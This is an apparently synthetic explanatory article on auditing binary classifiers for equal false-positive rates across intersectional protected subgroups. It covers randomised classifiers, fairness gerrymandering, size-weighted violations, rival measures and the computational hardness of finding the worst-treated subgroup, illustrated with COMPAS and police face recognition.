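# Equal false-positive rates across protected subgroups: auditing a randomised classifier for disparity

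## False positives, protected groups and classifiers that decide by chance

Equality of false-positive rates is a fairness criterion in machine learning for binary classifiers, which predict whether a person has some trait by labelling them 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). A false positive is a person who lacks the trait but is labelled 1. The criterion requires that people without the trait be labelled 1 at the same rate, whatever their race, sex, age or other protected attribute.

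A well-known dispute over equal false-positive rates concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that rates how dangerous a criminal defendant is likely to be. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, describe an earlier analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that among those who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. That analysis compared two groups, whereas Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, asked for equal rates across a huge family of subgroups, such as every combination of race, sex and age. They framed the search for the worst-treated subgroup as a computational problem, and their solution uses classifiers that decide partly by chance.

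### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a small invented population of 400 people, the four-cell example: 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. In each cell, 50 people have the trait (true label 1) and 50 do not (true label 0). The layout comes from a toy example in Kearns and colleagues' paper, in which race, sex and the true label are all evenly split and independent of one another. Suppose a classifier h₁ labels the 400 people as follows.

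| | Label 1 | Label 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label 1 | 144 true positives | 56 false negatives | 200 |
| True label 0 | 36 false positives | 164 true negatives | 200 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The error rate is the share of all people with a wrong label: (36 + 56) / 400 = 23%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives, meaning people whose true label is 0, who get the label 1: 36 / 200 = 18%.
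- The false-negative rate is the share of people with the trait who get the label 0: 56 / 200 = 28%.
- Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct: 144 / 180 = 80%.

The same 36 people account for both the FPR of 18% and the 20% of flags that are wrong, which is why precision is 80%. The FPR matters to a person without the trait because it is their risk of being flagged, while a police officer with a list of flagged people cares about the 20%, the chance that a name on the list is wrong. An audit can find parity on one measure and disparity on the other. *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a toolkit for bias audits, applied it to COMPAS data and found that the FPRs of women and men were close enough to pass its test, but the share of positive labels that were wrong was 1.34 times as high for women as for men.

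### Why count false positives, and why among negatives only

How much a false positive matters depends on what follows the label. *Aequitas* separates "assistive" interventions, where the harm is missing someone who needed help, from "punitive" ones, where the harm is burdening someone who should have been left alone. Pretrial detention is punitive, because a defendant whom the classifier wrongly marks as dangerous may be jailed until trial. A benefit claimant wrongly selected for a fraud investigation has to prove that their claim is honest.

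Many of the current cases come from police face recognition. Some British forces are testing a version in which officers stop suspects in the street and check their faces against a watchlist. A deputy commissioner at the UK's data-protection regulator has warned that a false match can lead to "wrongful intervention, accusation or arrest", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. In the United States, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. One Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

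The denominator of a false-positive rate should include only negatives, the people without the trait, because only they can be wrongly flagged. Dividing by everyone in a group would mix the classifier's mistakes with how common the trait is. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 50 negatives in the first and 90 in the second, and a classifier wrongly flags one negative in ten in both. It wrongly flags 5 people in the first group and 9 in the second. Dividing by 100 would give rates of 5% and 9%. The second group would look almost twice as badly treated, although a person without the trait runs the same risk in either group.

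Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to get a positive label, right or wrong. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out a worse defect in this standard in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*: it rules out even a perfect classifier whenever the trait is more common in one group. Requiring equal FPRs never rules out a perfect classifier, because its FPR is zero in every group.

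*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) criticises this measure for imperfect classifiers, arguing that FPRs will generally differ when the trait is more common in one group, even if the predictions rest on good information. In its pretrial data, the risk scores ranked black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants. The AUC (the chance that a random person with the trait scores above a random person without it) was 0.76 against 0.75, yet the FPR for black defendants was much higher. Making predictions less accurate can also sometimes lower a group's FPR. A gap in FPRs therefore shows that people without the trait are wrongly flagged more often in one group, but further evidence is needed to show that the classifier is worse at judging that group.

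The FPR also does not count false negatives, a limitation that *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes. In the four-cell example, 50 of the 56 false negatives could be white women. The classifier h₁ would then have missed every white woman with the trait, but no group's FPR would change.

In practice, the negatives used to calculate a false-positive rate may not be the people harmed by the errors. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the face-search software behind the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory calculated the false-positive rate over searches for people who had no picture in the database, so each negative was a search. The direct harm from a false match falls on the person whose stored picture appears in the list of candidates, not on the unknown person in the submitted image.

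### Classifiers that decide by chance

An ordinary classifier h always gives the same person the same label. A randomised classifier D is a probability distribution over ordinary classifiers. It decides each case by drawing one h according to D and applying it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) use randomised classifiers in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* because they can achieve better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the single classifiers they are made from.

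Write D(h) for the probability of drawing h. The error rate and the FPR of D are then weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{err}(D)=\sum_h D(h)\,\mathrm{err}(h),\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(D)=\sum_h D(h)\,\mathrm{FPR}(h).$$

The draw does not depend on who the person is, so each h has probability D(h) of being drawn for negatives, as for everybody else. When drawn, h flags a share FPR(h) of the negatives. Summing D(h)FPR(h) over all h gives the formula. The same argument works for the negatives in any subgroup, because whether someone is, for example, a black man with true label 0 does not depend on which h is drawn.

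Classifier h₁ wrongly flags 18 of the 50 negatives among black men and 6 of the 50 in each of the other three cells, for a total of 36 false positives. A second classifier, h₂, flags fewer people, with 20 false positives and 88 false negatives. It wrongly flags 2 of the 50 negatives among black men and, like h₁, 6 of the 50 in each other cell. The mixture in this example draws h₁ with probability ¼ and h₂ with probability ¾.

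| | h₁ | h₂ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 23% | 27% | 26% |
| FPR, all negatives | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| FPR, black men | 36% | 4% | 12% |
| FPR, each other cell | 12% | 12% | 12% |

For black men the sum is ¼ × 36% + ¾ × 4% = 9% + 3% = 12%. The FPR for black men is higher than for everyone else under h₁ and lower under h₂, but the mixture has the same FPR in all four cells. The mixture also makes slightly fewer mistakes than h₂ alone.

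Precision does not average like this, because its denominator is the number of people h flags, which changes with h. Mixing h₁ half and half with a classifier that never flags anyone lowers the FPR from 18% to 9%, but precision stays at 80% because every flag still comes from h₁. The classifier that never flags anyone has no precision to average. Agarwal and colleagues leave equal precision out of the criteria their method can handle because its denominator depends on h.

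An equivalent description of the lottery, used by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, is a function d(x) that gives the probability of a positive label for a person with features x. Someone whom h₁ flags and h₂ does not has d(x) = ¼. The averages in the table hold over many draws, and whether they mean much to a person who gets only one draw is a separate question.

### What the Auditor sees

In Kearns and colleagues' model, each person has protected attributes x, other features x′ and a true label y. The classifier may use both x and x′, but the Auditor sees only x, y and the decision. The Auditor need not even know that x′ exists. In the paper's example, a credit-scoring company might use proprietary features or consumer data bought from elsewhere. In the four-cell example, the Auditor's file has 400 rows, each with a race, a sex, a true label and a decision. A row for a wrongly flagged black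 man reads "black, male, 0, 1". Counting such rows is enough to find the 18 in 50 without access to the model.

Hardt and colleagues call tests of this kind oblivious because they depend only on the joint statistics of label, decision and protected attribute. Often no other test is possible, since companies keep the workings of their scores private. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations with quite different causes, and perhaps different verdicts about fairness, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. An audit can therefore establish that a gap exists without establishing its cause.

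The true label, y, is the hardest item in the file to obtain. In the pretrial setting, it records whether a defendant would have committed a violent crime if released, which nobody observes for a defendant who stayed in jail. The theory assumes y is known.

It also uses "auditor" in a narrow sense. Kearns and colleagues define an auditing algorithm as a search procedure that takes samples of these rows. It either reports that the classifier is fair, within a set tolerance, or returns a certificate, which is a specific subgroup whose treatment exceeds that tolerance. The algorithm has no legal powers and does not assess how an organisation runs itself.

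Outside inspectors do a different job from the Auditor, and the British face-search system was examined in both ways. The National Physical Laboratory measured error rates by ethnicity, sex and age, which is close to the Auditor's work, except that the laboratory chose the groups in advance. The government then asked the police inspectorate to examine how the system was used, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's results. The inspectors reported in November 2026. They found investigators who did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, users who uploaded blurred pictures, and custody images that the police should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian. None of those faults would appear in a file of attributes, labels and decisions.

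### One criterion under several names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in this field. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues call equal FPRs "predictive equality", while Kearns and colleagues call them "equal opportunity" and cite Hardt and colleagues for that phrase. But Hardt and colleagues use it to mean equal true-positive rates. In lending, this would require that the same share of applicants who would repay a loan get one in each group.

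The two usages describe the same criterion with labels 0 and 1 swapped. Hardt and colleagues treat label 1 as the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so their criterion protects people who deserve a benefit. Where label 1 brings a burden, the people who need protection are those with true label 0. A reader who applies Hardt and colleagues' definition to this second case without swapping the labels will check people with true label 1 instead of those with true label 0.

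Equal precision is usually called "predictive parity", which is also easy to confuse with "predictive equality". Confusing these two changes the mathematics, because Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that when the trait is more common in one group, an imperfect classifier with equal precision must have unequal false-positive or false-negative rates.

| What is equal across groups | Name, and who uses it |
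|---|---|
| False-positive rate | "Predictive equality" (Corbett-Davies and colleagues); "equal opportunity" (Kearns and colleagues) |
| True-positive rate (100% minus the false-negative rate) | "Equal opportunity" (Hardt and colleagues) |
| Both of these rates | "Equalised odds" (Hardt and colleagues); "error rate balance" (*Fair prediction with disparate impact*) |
| Precision | "Predictive parity" (*Fair prediction with disparate impact*) |

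The papers also use the symbol D differently. Kearns and colleagues use it for the randomised classifier, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use it for the data distribution and write Q for the classifier.

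## How equal false-positive rates become a constraint

Equal false-positive rates are one half of a stricter criterion called equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues define it as independence: among people with the same true label, the decision must be independent of the protected attribute. With two labels this comes to two equations for every group a:

$$\Pr[h=1\mid a,\,y=1]=\Pr[h=1\mid y=1],\qquad \Pr[h=1\mid a,\,y=0]=\Pr[h=1\mid y=0].$$

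The first equation equalises true-positive rates and the second equalises false-positive rates. A classifier that flags nobody satisfies both, and so does one that flags everybody. The equations are therefore useful only as constraints on a search for the classifier with the lowest error.

### Two inequalities for every equality

Agarwal and colleagues write such constraints in the form

$$M\mu(h)\le c.$$

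Here μ(h) is a list of averages that describe how h behaves, each row of the matrix M combines some of those averages into one constraint, and c lists how much slack each constraint has. For false positives with two groups, men and women, μ has three entries: the FPR of men, the FPR of women and the overall FPR, written μ_m, μ_w and μ_*. The equation μ_m = μ_* holds exactly when μ_m − μ_* ≤ 0 and μ_* − μ_m ≤ 0. Doing the same for women gives four rows:

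$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\-1&0&1\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\mu_m\\ \mu_w\\ \mu_*\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\\c_3\\c_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If every c is zero, the rates must be exactly equal. If every c is 0.02, each group's FPR may lie up to two percentage points above or below the overall rate. The slack can also differ from row to row, so a designer could let the men's rate fall further below the overall rate than rise above it. Full equalised odds needs a second set of rows for people with true label 1.

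The rates of a randomised classifier D are weighted averages, so each row is a linear inequality in the probabilities D(h), and the error rate is also linear in them. Therefore, if two classifiers satisfy all the constraints, every mixture of them does too.

### Why calibration does not fit

Each average in μ covers the people who meet some condition, such as being a man with true label 0. Agarwal and colleagues require that this condition not depend on h. Calibration breaks this rule because it requires, for example, that 70% of the people who receive a score of 70% have the trait, and who receives that score depends on the classifier. Equal precision also breaks it, because precision is calculated over the people h labels positive.

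The trouble shows up as soon as classifiers are mixed. Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, each have equal precision for men and women:

| | Men flagged | Correct | Women flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 8 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| f₂ | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Even mixture, on average | 25 | 14 (56%) | 25 | 18.5 (74%) |

The mixture has a precision gap of 18 points, although neither of the classifiers it combines has a gap, so the classifiers with equal precision do not form a convex set. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) deals with this by relaxing the non-convex constraints to linear ones. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) keeps precision as a ratio and treats such constraints as "linear fractional", which require separate methods.

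### A classifier that is fair to men, women, black people and white people

So far the groups have been men and women. With different numbers, the four-cell example shows what can go wrong when the constraints cover only such broad groups. Each cell still has 100 people, but the trait is now more common in two of the cells. A new classifier, h₁, flags every black man and every white woman and nobody else.

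| | True label 1 | True label 0 | Flagged by h₁ | False positives | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Black women | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White men | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White women | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Everyone | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |

h₁ produces 80 false positives and 80 false negatives, so its error rate is 160 / 400 = 0.40. Of the 100 men with true label 0, it flags the 40 who are black, which gives men an FPR of 0.40. Women, black people and white people also have 100 negatives and 40 false positives each, so every marginal group has the overall FPR of 0.40. Each group also has a true-positive rate of 0.60, so h₁ satisfies full equalised odds for race and for sex. Yet it wrongly flags every black man without the trait and no black woman without it.

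Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result. In their evenly split toy case, the same classifier is no better than a coin toss, so nobody would have a reason to build it. With the numbers above, h₁ is the most accurate rule anyone can make from race and sex alone, because it gives each cell the label that most of its members have. A search for the lowest error therefore produces the gerrymander without anyone intending it, and constraints on the marginal groups do not prevent it.

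### Weighting each gap by size

The remedy is to add constraints for the subgroups as well. Kearns and colleagues start from a class G of subgroups, each defined by the protected attributes. For a subgroup g they define

$$\alpha(g)=\Pr[g(x)=1,\;y=0],\qquad \beta(g,D)=\bigl|\mathrm{FPR}(D)-\mathrm{FPR}(D,g)\bigr|,$$

where g(x) = 1 means that a person with protected attributes x belongs to g, and FPR(D, g) is the false-positive rate within g. The classifier passes at tolerance γ if

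$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g,D)\le\gamma\quad\text{for every } g\in G.$$

Of the 400 people, 40 are black men with true label 0, so α = 0.10. Their FPR is 1 and the overall FPR is 0.40, so β = 0.60 and the violation is 0.06. For black women, α = 60 / 400 = 0.15 and β = 0.40, so the violation is also 0.06. White women have the same figures as black men, and white men the same as black women. All four cells therefore violate the constraint by 0.06, while every marginal group has zero violation.

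The product can be read as a head count. If h₁ flagged black men without the trait at the overall rate of 40%, it would flag 16 of them. It flags 40, which is a surplus of 24 people, or 24 / 400 = 0.06 of the population. Among black women, the overall rate would give 24 false positives and h₁ produces none, a shortfall of 24. The violation is the number of false positives above or below what the overall rate would give, divided by the whole population. In a city of a million people, γ = 0.005 allows a surplus of 5,000 false positives in any one subgroup. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) objects that a decision maker may find a limit on a size-weighted gap hard to use. The limit is fairly concrete as a head count, but it doesn't show how far the subgroup's false-positive rate is from the overall rate.

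The head count also explains why a subgroup and its complement always have the same violation. The overall FPR is the average over all negatives, so if black men have 24 more false positives than the average rate implies, everyone else together must have 24 fewer. The others are 160 negatives with 40 false positives, an FPR of 0.25. For them, α = 0.40 and β = 0.15, and the product is again 0.06. A very large subgroup gets as little weight as a very small one because its complement is small.

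The definition fits the linear form because dividing by α(g) turns it into a pair of inequalities like those for men and women, with a slack of γ / α(g). At γ = 0.01, black men may have an FPR up to 10 points from the average, and a subgroup one-tenth their size may be up to 100 points away. In Agarwal and colleagues' notation, the entries of c determine whether subgroups are weighted by size.

### The largest violation any subgroup can have

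How bad could a violation be if G contained every possible subgroup? Take an ordinary, non-random classifier h and build the worst subgroup one person at a time. Each flagged negative who joins raises the surplus by 1 − FPR, and each unflagged negative lowers it by FPR. The surplus is largest when the subgroup contains all the flagged negatives and none of the others. Flagged negatives are a share Pr[y = 0] · FPR of the population, so the largest violation is

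$$\Pr[y=0]\cdot \mathrm{FPR}(h)\cdot\bigl(1-\mathrm{FPR}(h)\bigr).$$

For h₁ this ceiling is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. The subgroup of everyone h₁ flags, which is all black men and all white women, reaches it. The subgroup's negatives are 80 of the 400 people, and their FPR is 1, which is 0.60 above the overall FPR, so the product is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. A randomised classifier with the same overall FPR cannot exceed this ceiling.

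The ceiling depends only on the share of negatives and the overall FPR, not on race or sex. If every subgroup were allowed, every ordinary classifier would sit exactly at its ceiling, and the constraint would no longer concern protected groups. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to "the people it misclassified", a group that exists only once the classifier has made its errors. They therefore define subgroups from protected attributes alone and keep G structured enough that an auditor cannot fit a subgroup to the errors.

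Subgroups are often defined by conjunctions of attributes, such as "black and male". A conjunction can require each binary attribute, exclude it or leave it open, so d attributes give 3ᵈ subgroups. Race and sex, treated as binary, give nine: the four cells, the four marginal groups and the whole population. Attributes with more than two values can make the number far higher. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) counts about 56 million conjunctions in one US census dataset with 12 protected attributes, so finding the one with the largest disparity is a serious computational problem.

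Another choice for G is the class of linear threshold functions. These give each attribute a weight, add up a person's weights and include the person in the subgroup if the total passes a cut-off. No such function can include black men and white women while leaving out the other two cells, so the worst violation by h₁ is 0.06 in both classes, half of the ceiling. It would be 0.12 in a class that included "black men or white women". The same classifier can pass or fail depending on G, so a reported violation means little unless the report also names the class.

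The ceiling also helps with reading values of γ. The definition lets γ run from 0 to 1, but FPR × (1 − FPR) is never more than a quarter, so a tolerance of 0.25 or more rules out nothing. Published values are much smaller. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, ran their algorithm with γ between 0 and 0.03, and Němeček and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.005. How strict these are depends on how often the classifier flags negatives. In a population that is half negative:

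| Overall FPR | Ceiling | γ = 0.01 as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.120 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.045 | 22% |
| 2% | 0.0098 | over 100%: every classifier passes |

A classifier with an FPR of 2% could have all its false positives in a single subgroup and still satisfy the constraint at γ = 0.01. Němeček and colleagues lowered γ to 0.005 on one of their five datasets because a model trained without a fairness constraint already met the 0.01 limit.

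### What the size weight does to small groups

In a hypothetical city of a million people, half are negatives and a classifier's overall FPR is 10%. One minority has 10,000 negatives, 1% of the population, and the classifier wrongly flags 60% of them. The gap is 50 points and the violation is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, so the classifier passes at γ = 0.005. If the minority's negatives were less than 0.5% of the population, the classifier would pass however many of them it flagged, because no gap can exceed 100 points.

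Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, raised this objection early, using the version of the definition that compares positive labels instead of false positives. In their toy case, the majority gets a positive label with probability 0.8 and the minority with probability 0.1. The weighted violation is 0.7 × p × (1 − p), where p is the minority's share of the population. It falls from 0.175 when the minority is half the population to about 0.007 when it is 1%, although the two probabilities stay the same. On census data, per-group violations tended to rise with group size, which makes a small minority unlikely ever to determine the result. They accept that someone who cares about total welfare could defend the weighting, but argue that it fits poorly with intersectionality, the body of thought, rooted in black feminism, about how forms of disadvantage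 combine.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a requirement of "minimal justice", under which the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others, least of all for groups with a history of discrimination. The weighted definition, however, allows a gap c times larger for a group c times smaller.

They also object that a company could keep its certificate by leaving a group under-represented in the data. Suppose a model scores 15% on some performance measure for one group and 85% overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor then collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, and the same model now fails under any tolerance between those two values. This objection is easier to answer than the first, because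 it arises when the auditor calculates α from the collected data. Kearns and colleagues define α on the underlying population, so an auditor who knows the true population shares can reweight the data to match them.

Kearns and colleagues defend the size weight as necessary for estimation, and Foulds and colleagues concede that dropping it means losing the guarantees that a result from a sample generalises to the population. In a file of 1,000 people drawn from the city above, the minority would have about 10 negatives, so each false positive would move its FPR by about 10 percentage points. The weighted violation would move by only about 0.001, because it counts people as a share of the whole file. An auditor can therefore estimate it for a huge number of subgroups, whereas an unweighted search over the same subgroups would turn up tiny ones with extreme rates by chance.

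This is a good reason to discount groups with few records, but α measures the group's share of the population. In a file that covers the whole city, the minority has 10,000 negatives, and the sampling error on its FPR is about half a point. Chance could not plausibly explain a 50-point gap, yet the violation is still 0.005. The statistical reply justifies a discount that shrinks as records accumulate, whereas weighting by α applies the same discount however many records there are. Agarwal and colleagues come closer to what the argument supports. They set a slack for each constraint and add a separate allowance for sampling error.

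### Rival measures

Neither theory nor law settles which measure to use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out, the Act does not specify how to measure it.

The simplest alternative is to drop the weight and ignore groups below a minimum size. *APFEx* (2025) uses an unweighted measure for true-positive rates, the largest difference between any two intersectional groups. The same measure applied to false positives would give h₁ a score of 1, the difference between black men and black women. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) sets a minimum size, comparing a group's error rates only if the group has at least 100 test records, 30 positives and 30 negatives. Dropping the weight and setting a minimum size gives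 the minority in the large city full protection. However, a group with 29 negatives gets no protection, and groups just above the minimum still have noisy rates. One of the paper's comparisons by race uses groups of 43 and 31 positive cases.

Ratio measures divide one group's rate by another's. Foulds and colleagues' "differential fairness" generalises the 80% rule from US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. It requires the ratio of two groups' probabilities to lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every pair of intersectional groups and every outcome. The 80% rule corresponds to ε of about 0.22. The bound does not depend on group size, and a classifier that satisfies it for all the intersectional groups also satisfies it for the marginal groups.

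The ratio of false-positive rates is the same for 3% and 1% as for 60% and 20%, although the second gap affects far more of the people in the group. Ratios also fail when a rate is zero, as it is for black women under h₁. Foulds and colleagues can avoid this by smoothing the estimates with a prior, which in effect adds a few imaginary records to each group. Němeček and colleagues warn that many protected attributes leave many groups nearly empty, so the prior determines the result.

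Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) is closely related to the weighted violation. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a distance between two distributions, equal to the largest difference between them in any conjunction's share. For false positives, the two distributions are the negatives whom the classifier flags and the negatives whom it does not. Under h₁, Black men are 40 of the 80 flagged negatives and none of the 120 unflagged ones, so their discrepancy is 0.5, and no other conjunction has a larger one.

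Maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD) is appealing partly because the amount of data it needs grows only linearly with the number of protected attributes. For total variation, an older distance that also takes in arbitrary unions of cells, the amount grows exponentially. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) provides a software toolkit that implements MSD and identifies the most affected subgroup.

In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues proved how the two measures are connected. For false positives, their result gives

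$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g,h)=\Pr[y=0]\cdot\mathrm{FPR}(h)\cdot(1-\mathrm{FPR}(h))\cdot\text{discrepancy}(g).$$

The discrepancy is the violation as a fraction of the ceiling, and for black men 0.12 × 0.5 gives the violation of 0.06. The factors in front are the same for every subgroup, so both measures always identify the same worst subgroup. MSD corrects for the overall FPR, which makes its values easier to compare between classifiers. It does not correct for subgroup size, so the minority in the city has a discrepancy of only 0.005 / 0.045, or about 0.11, despite a 50-point gap.

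The next table applies four measures to h₁ and to that minority, comparing each group's rate with the overall rate. The last column shows whether a fixed limit on the measure is linear in the probabilities D(h).

| Measure | h₁, worst conjunction | City minority | Linear in D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted violation | 0.06 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Unweighted gap | 0.60 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Ratio to the overall FPR | 0 (black women) | 6 | Yes |
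| Subgroup discrepancy | 0.50 | 0.11 | No |

A limit on the ratio is linear because "at most twice the overall rate" can be written as μ_g − 2μ_* ≤ 0. The discrepancy, like calibration, is nonlinear because it is a share of the people the classifier flags.

Several recent proposals replace fixed limits with statistical tests, so that the discount depends on the number of records. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) report a violation when chance does not plausibly explain the gap between a group and everyone else. They use a standard large-sample test where the counts are large enough and a Bayesian test elsewhere. They also show when the test cannot detect any disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets the unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members for detection to be possible, even if all of them are refused.

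With enough records, a significance test alone will flag a gap too small to matter, which is the opposite of the size weight's weakness. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tests whether each group's gap exceeds a set tolerance, and corrects for the number of groups tested. In its simulations with 26 groups, some of the test procedures it compared flagged too many groups whose gaps were within the tolerance at the sample sizes considered. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the test into a score, the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A gap of 20 points with an interval from 5 to 35 scores 5, but the same gap with an interval from −2 to 42 scores zero because the interval includes zero. For a small group, a score of zero often means that there is too little data to tell whether a gap exists.

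Someone then has to decide how to treat groups for which the data are inconclusive. Himmelreich and colleagues set out two rules that replace equality with a minimum level of performance for every group. Under the "optimist's" rule, a model counts as fair unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum. Under the "pessimist's" rule, it counts as unfair until the data show that every group is above it. A group with few records tends to pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the pessimist's rule gives a company a reason to collect more data on its smallest groups.

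## What is proved about finding the worst-treated subgroup

Whatever the tolerance, auditing means searching G for the subgroup with the largest violation. This can be done by hand for nine subgroups, but for millions it becomes a problem in the theory of computation. There are fairly precise results on when a fast search can succeed, and they all start from the fact that the size-weighted violation is a sum over people.

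### A score for every negative

Let pᵢ be the probability that the randomised classifier D flags person i. For an ordinary classifier, pᵢ is 0 or 1. Give each person with true label 0 the score

$$s_i=p_i-\mathrm{FPR}(D),$$

and give everyone with true label 1 a score of zero. Adding up the scores in a subgroup g and dividing by the population size n gives its signed violation:

$$v(g)=\frac1n\sum_{i\,:\,g(x_i)=1}s_i=\alpha(g)\,\bigl(\mathrm{FPR}(D,g)-\mathrm{FPR}(D)\bigr).$$

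The second equality holds because the pᵢ of the negatives in g sum to the number of those negatives times FPR(D, g), and the number of those negatives divided by n is α(g). The absolute value of v(g) is the violation, α times β. Its sign shows whether the subgroup has a surplus or a shortfall of false positives.

In the four-cell example, h₁ flags every black man and every white woman, and its overall FPR is 0.40. A flagged negative therefore scores 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and an unflagged negative scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4.

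| | Negatives | Score of each | Total score | Signed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 40 | +0.6 | +24 | +0.06 |
| Black women | 60 | −0.4 | −24 | −0.06 |
| White men | 60 | −0.4 | −24 | −0.06 |
| White women | 40 | +0.6 | +24 | +0.06 |

Larger subgroups need only addition. Men as a whole score 24 − 24 = 0, and so does every other marginal group.

The same method works when decisions are randomised, though the scores change. Suppose D draws h₁ half the time and otherwise draws a classifier that flags nobody. The people whom h₁ flags then have pᵢ = 0.5 and the overall FPR is 0.20, so negatives score +0.3 if h₁ flags them and −0.2 if it doesn't. Black men's scores total 40 × 0.3 = 12, and their violation is 12 / 400 = 0.03, half of what it was under h₁ alone. An auditor who sees only one decision per person can use the observed 0 or 1 in place of pᵢ, and the total will be right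 on average.

The Auditor needs a rule from G that includes as many high scores as possible and few low ones. Without the restriction to G, it could take everyone with a positive score. But a conjunction that includes both black men and white women has to include everybody, so the low scores cancel the high ones.

### Two classification problems

Machine learning already has a name for this task. In cost-sensitive classification, each person i carries a cost cᵢ⁰ for the label 0 and a cost cᵢ¹ for the label 1, and the learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost from a fixed class. In an audit the rule is the subgroup g, and "label 1" means "put this person in the subgroup". Adding the same amount to both of a person's costs raises the total of every rule equally, so only the difference between them matters. Kearns and colleagues therefore set the cost of leaving anyone out to zero. Including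 a person with true label 1 also costs nothing. For negatives the cost of inclusion is

$$c_i^1=-\frac1n\bigl(p_i-\mathrm{FPR}(D)\bigr)\ \text{ to find rates above the average,}$$

$$c_i^1=+\frac1n\bigl(p_i-\mathrm{FPR}(D)\bigr)\ \text{ to find rates below it.}$$

The Auditor solves both problems and keeps whichever subgroup has the larger violation. (In the paper's notation, the plus sign marks the constraint for rates below the average, which is easy to misread.)

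In the search for subgroups whose false-positive rate under h₁ is above the average, including a flagged negative has a cost of −0.6 / 400 = −0.0015, and including an unflagged one has a cost of +0.001. Black men have a total cost of 40 × −0.0015 = −0.06. White women have the same total, and no conjunction has a lower one. Reversing the signs turns this into a search for rates below the average, where black women and white men tie for the lowest total at −0.06.

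These costs can also be read as a prediction task in which the Auditor tries to guess, from race and sex alone, which negatives the classifier flagged. Each of the 80 flagged negatives has a weight of 0.6 and each of the 120 unflagged ones has a weight of 0.4, so each group has a total weight of 48. A guess is useful only if it does better than guessing the same for everyone. Any learning program that accepts weights can attempt this task. Němeček and colleagues make a similar observation about their discrepancy measure, which amounts to minimising an error rate in which flagged and unflagged people count equally.

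### Auditing is as hard as learning

Agnostic learning is the task of finding a rule in a class that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, even if none fits perfectly. In weak agnostic learning, if some rule in the class beats a coin toss by a margin ε, the learner only has to return a rule that beats it by a smaller margin ε′. Kearns and colleagues define auditing similarly. If some subgroup has a violation of γ or more, the Auditor must, with high probability, return a certificate with a violation of at least γ′, where γ′ is no larger than γ. If no subgroup exceeds γ′, the Auditor must answer "fair". They proved that an algorithm for either auditing or weak agnostic learning can be used to do the other.

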